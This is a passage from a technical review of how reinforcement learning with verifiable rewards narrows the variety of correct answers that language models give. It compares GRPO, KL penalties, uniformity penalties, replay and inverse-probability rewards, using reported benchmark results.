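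With GRPO's batch-mean baseline, this movement would stop at 100% accuracy because every advantage would be zero. The experiment therefore shows that collapse within the face happens, but the noise that causes it is larger than in GRPO.

Adding a KL penalty preserved many paths but limited training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. In the unpenalised run, accuracy on new pairs fell late in training, as the paths disappeared. Losing tied answers didn't reduce accuracy on the training pairs, but some of the lost paths may have been useful for pairs the model hadn't seen.

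### Why a lower pass@k is weaker evidence

Many papers infer collapse from pass@k. D'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem on six standard mathematics tests, where the checker grades only the final answer.

| Test | Pass@32 before training | After Dr. GRPO | After Dr. GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| AMC23 | 87.5% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.8% | 54.6% | 62.0% |
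| Minerva | 47.4% | 49.1% | 54.0% |
| AIME24 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| AIME25 | 20.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% |

Pass@32 fell on four tests and rose on two. For a single prompt, pass@k depends only on Z, the total probability of a correct answer, so a fall means the model has become less likely to solve some problems.

Pass@32 can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 47.5%, and its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises the first success rate to 100% and lowers the second to 0, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@32 falls to 50%. These results don't depend on how the model divides probability among correct answers.

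Collapse within the face could still lower pass@k indirectly. If two methods work equally well on the training problems and the model drops one, it may fail on a new problem that only the dropped method solves. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss. Replay, which continues training on stored correct answers, recovered most of the lost coverage. On these problems the store treats all correct derivations as one solution, so replay did not balance different solutions. It probably helped by keeping correct answers likely on more problems.

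### How close does training stay to the starting model?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the initial policy. In their digit experiment, the five labels with the same parity as the digit are equally correct. They first trained a small network on 500 images of digits, each labelled at random with one of the five correct answers, and 500 images of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

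GRPO changed the network less and caused less forgetting than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels. Across methods, a curve based on the KL divergence D(π₀, π) on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. GRPO again preserved performance on unrelated tests better than supervised training did. For these models the curve accounted for 71% of the variation.

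On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods to find out why. Reinforcing only the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also penalised wrong answers behaved like supervised training. So training on its own samples kept the model close to where it started, and penalising wrong answers wasn't necessary.

These experiments measure total divergence and other overall distances, not the proportions among tied answers. Total divergence combines the drop in the probability of wrong answers with any change in how the policy divides probability among correct ones, and it can hide a large change in that division. In the three-answer example, softmax gradient and natural gradient have similar divergences at 99% success (0.24 and 0.18), but only softmax gradient has more than doubled the ratio between the two correct answers.

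The digit experiment could settle the question if someone compared the probabilities of the five tied labels before and after training. So far it shows that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model than imitation of arbitrary labels does. The trained model could still have concentrated much of its probability on a few of the tied labels.

### Making a spread-out policy the target

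If models lose correct answers because the reward is the same for each, an objective that favours spreading probability evenly across them should help. Several groups have tried this, and their results test both the explanation and the remedy.

Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. In practice, their method gives a correct sample a larger share of the update if the model assigned it a lower probability. They trained three models on 10,000 competition problems and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the averages.

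| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, uniformity penalty | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, uniformity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Pass@64 rose by 3.5 to 4.8 points, and the smallest model lost 2 points of pass@1. The largest single gain, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, is four problems out of 30. Since pass@64 depends only on Z, these gains don't directly show that the model gave more varied correct answers.

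A second measure, which does reflect variety, is the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that don't appear in the model's other correct answers to the same problem. On average it rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154, which fits the fact that the bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers. Two answers can use different expressions but the same method, so this measure is less exact than counting colourings.

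When d'Aliberti and colleagues tried the uniformity penalty on their own benchmark, without tuning it, they found no consistent gain across tasks. Under the formula, if all the correct answers in a batch are the same, they get equal weights and the update is the same as in GRPO, so the method can't bring back a solution that the model no longer samples.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides the reward of each correct answer by that answer's frequency in the batch. If a batch of 16 samples contains 12 copies of one correct answer and two of another, each copy of the first receives 16/12 and each copy of the second receives 8, so each answer receives 16 in total. The experiments used HypoSpace, a benchmark where the model must propose explanations that fit given data, and measured the fraction of all valid explanations that appeared in the model's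 samples. All three methods in the table penalised KL divergence from the initial model.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse-probability rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the measure counts valid explanations found and doesn't show how often the model was wrong. The method was also sensitive to its settings. To avoid extreme rewards, it treats any frequency below a floor as equal to the floor. With a floor of 0.2, the score for causal graphs was 17.6% with batches of four, 43.9% with 16, 25.6% with 32 and 42.2% with 64.

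FlowRL trains the model to match a whole distribution of outcomes instead of maximising expected reward, but it did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks. Targeting a distribution is therefore not enough to keep several correct answers if training doesn't reach the target or the target is uneven.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested their bonus for good answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The bonus makes all the good answers equally likely under the penalised optimum. They report greater diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Without the bonus, swapping the arguments of the KL penalty did not produce a varied policy. The one-prompt theory predicts this for exact ties, because both directions of the penalty keep tied answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so any unequal probabilities remain.

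Lochab and colleagues describe a related method by Li and Li that uses a different family of divergences to keep the previous policy's proportions. It should resist drift, but it wouldn't restore an answer that was already rare.

The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues stores one example of each correct solution the model finds, up to 16 per prompt. Training then regularly raises the probability of all stored examples for a prompt, weighting them equally. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, adding replay to Dr. GRPO raised average diversity by 0.29 and pass@8 by 34 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gains were 0.13 and 28 points.

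Much of this improvement comes from effects of replay that have little to do with ties. Replay also provides a training signal when every new answer in a batch is wrong, and it prevents a model from forgetting how to solve a prompt. In one run on the equation task, Qwen2.5-7B trained without replay ended with no correct answers in 4,096 attempts. With replay it reached a pass@8 of 74%, but its diversity was only 0.02.

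In a further experiment, d'Aliberti and colleagues separated the effect of replaying stored correct answers from the effect of aiming for an even split among them. Both versions replayed stored answers, but one weighted them equally and the other weighted them in proportion to how often the model had found each solution. Among eight answers to a prompt, equal weighting produced on average 0.32 more distinct solutions beyond the first. Pass@8 differed by only one point, well within the uncertainty. This is good evidence that the weights among correct answers affect diversity independently of accuracy.

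Replay needs extra computation and a checker that detects when two answers are the same solution. It can't preserve a solution the model has never found.

In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced policy gradient with Q-learning, which trains the model's logits to predict the value of each next step. Valid next steps have equal values, so their logits approach the same number and the model keeps varying its choice among them. This worked only when the researchers also penalised each invalid step. With a reward for the final outcome alone, accuracy fell almost to zero.

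Another drawback of the method is that the model must sample at a low temperature to be accurate, which means dividing the logits by a small number first. In the theoretical limit, a valid step's logit is 1 and an invalid step's is 0 or −1, so ordinary sampling would make a valid step only about 2.7 or 7.4 times as likely as an invalid one. At a temperature of 0.1, it is at least 22,000 times as likely.

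These results show that networks of this size can represent several correct answers to a prompt, since the same networks kept more solutions when the training signal favoured them. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain the loss of variety.

### Where real training differs from the one-prompt theory

**Shared parameters.** The one-prompt theory gives each prompt its own logits, but d'Aliberti and colleagues found lower diversity even on prompts the model had never trained on. The collapse must have spread through the parameters that the prompts share.

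Sharing parameters across prompts can also speed up the drift. Each training prompt received only eight updates of its own, too few for much drift unless the steps are very large. But all 3,072 updates in a run could strengthen a common habit, such as starting a colouring with 1. If each of the 384 prompts pushes such a habit by one unit, the total is typically about 20 units when the directions are random, but 384 when they agree. Shared parameters may therefore amplify a systematic preference more than independent noise.

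GRPO usually takes several steps on each batch and clips the objective, which removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%. In a correct answer, a token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012 on that batch, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Clipping could therefore slow the recovery of rare answers. But diversity can collapse without it, since diversity still fell when d'Aliberti and colleagues took only one step per batch, where clipping has no effect because no probability has changed yet.

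They also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Adam follows a different path from both the softmax gradient and the natural gradient, so the endpoints calculated for those two methods are only a guide.

The limits in the theory describe endless training, but real runs are finite. Lowering the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, with the same number of updates, left diversity at 0.06 on the colouring task and 0.08 on the snack task, compared with almost 0 at the usual rate. The smaller steps reduced both the drift and the noise, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

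**Near-ties.** Two methods of solving a problem may both be able to succeed every time, yet succeed at different rates given the model's current skill. Suppose a model finishes a colouring correctly half the time after writing 1 as the first digit, but only a fifth of the time after writing 3. Writing 1 then earns more reward on average, so training to maximise expected reward favours it until the model learns to finish equally well after 3. By then, the model may rarely write 3.

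A KL penalty doesn't remove this effect. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the penalised policy weights each next step by exp(p/λ), where p is the current chance that the step leads to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, a step that succeeds 90% of the time gets 20 times the weight of one that succeeds 60% of the time. Some of the measured loss of solutions may therefore come from unequal success rates rather than drift between exact ties.

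Unlike correct-or-incorrect rewards, learned reward models give graded scores that rarely tie exactly. When a single answer scores highest, the face of optimal policies contains only the policy that always gives that answer, so concentrating on it is collapse onto the face.

A language model can usually express the same solution in many ways, and the theory's predictions depend on whether we count strings or solutions. Suppose solution A has total probability 0.4, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and solution B has probability 0.3 in a single wording. If every string has its own logit, the softmax gradient raises B's logit 75 times as fast as the logit of each wording of A, so B overtakes A. If changes to the network's parameters move all the wordings of A together, A can keep its lead.

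The choice of what counts as a distinct answer also affects the remedies. A policy that is uniform over correct strings gives more probability to solutions that can be worded in many ways. Lochab and colleagues' theory groups responses with the same strategy into one answer, but their training method weights individual samples by probability. The grid experiment in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has an agent that can reach either of two goals by many paths. Inverse-probability rewards kept both goals but left only a few paths to each, because the method balanced probability between the goals and not among the paths.
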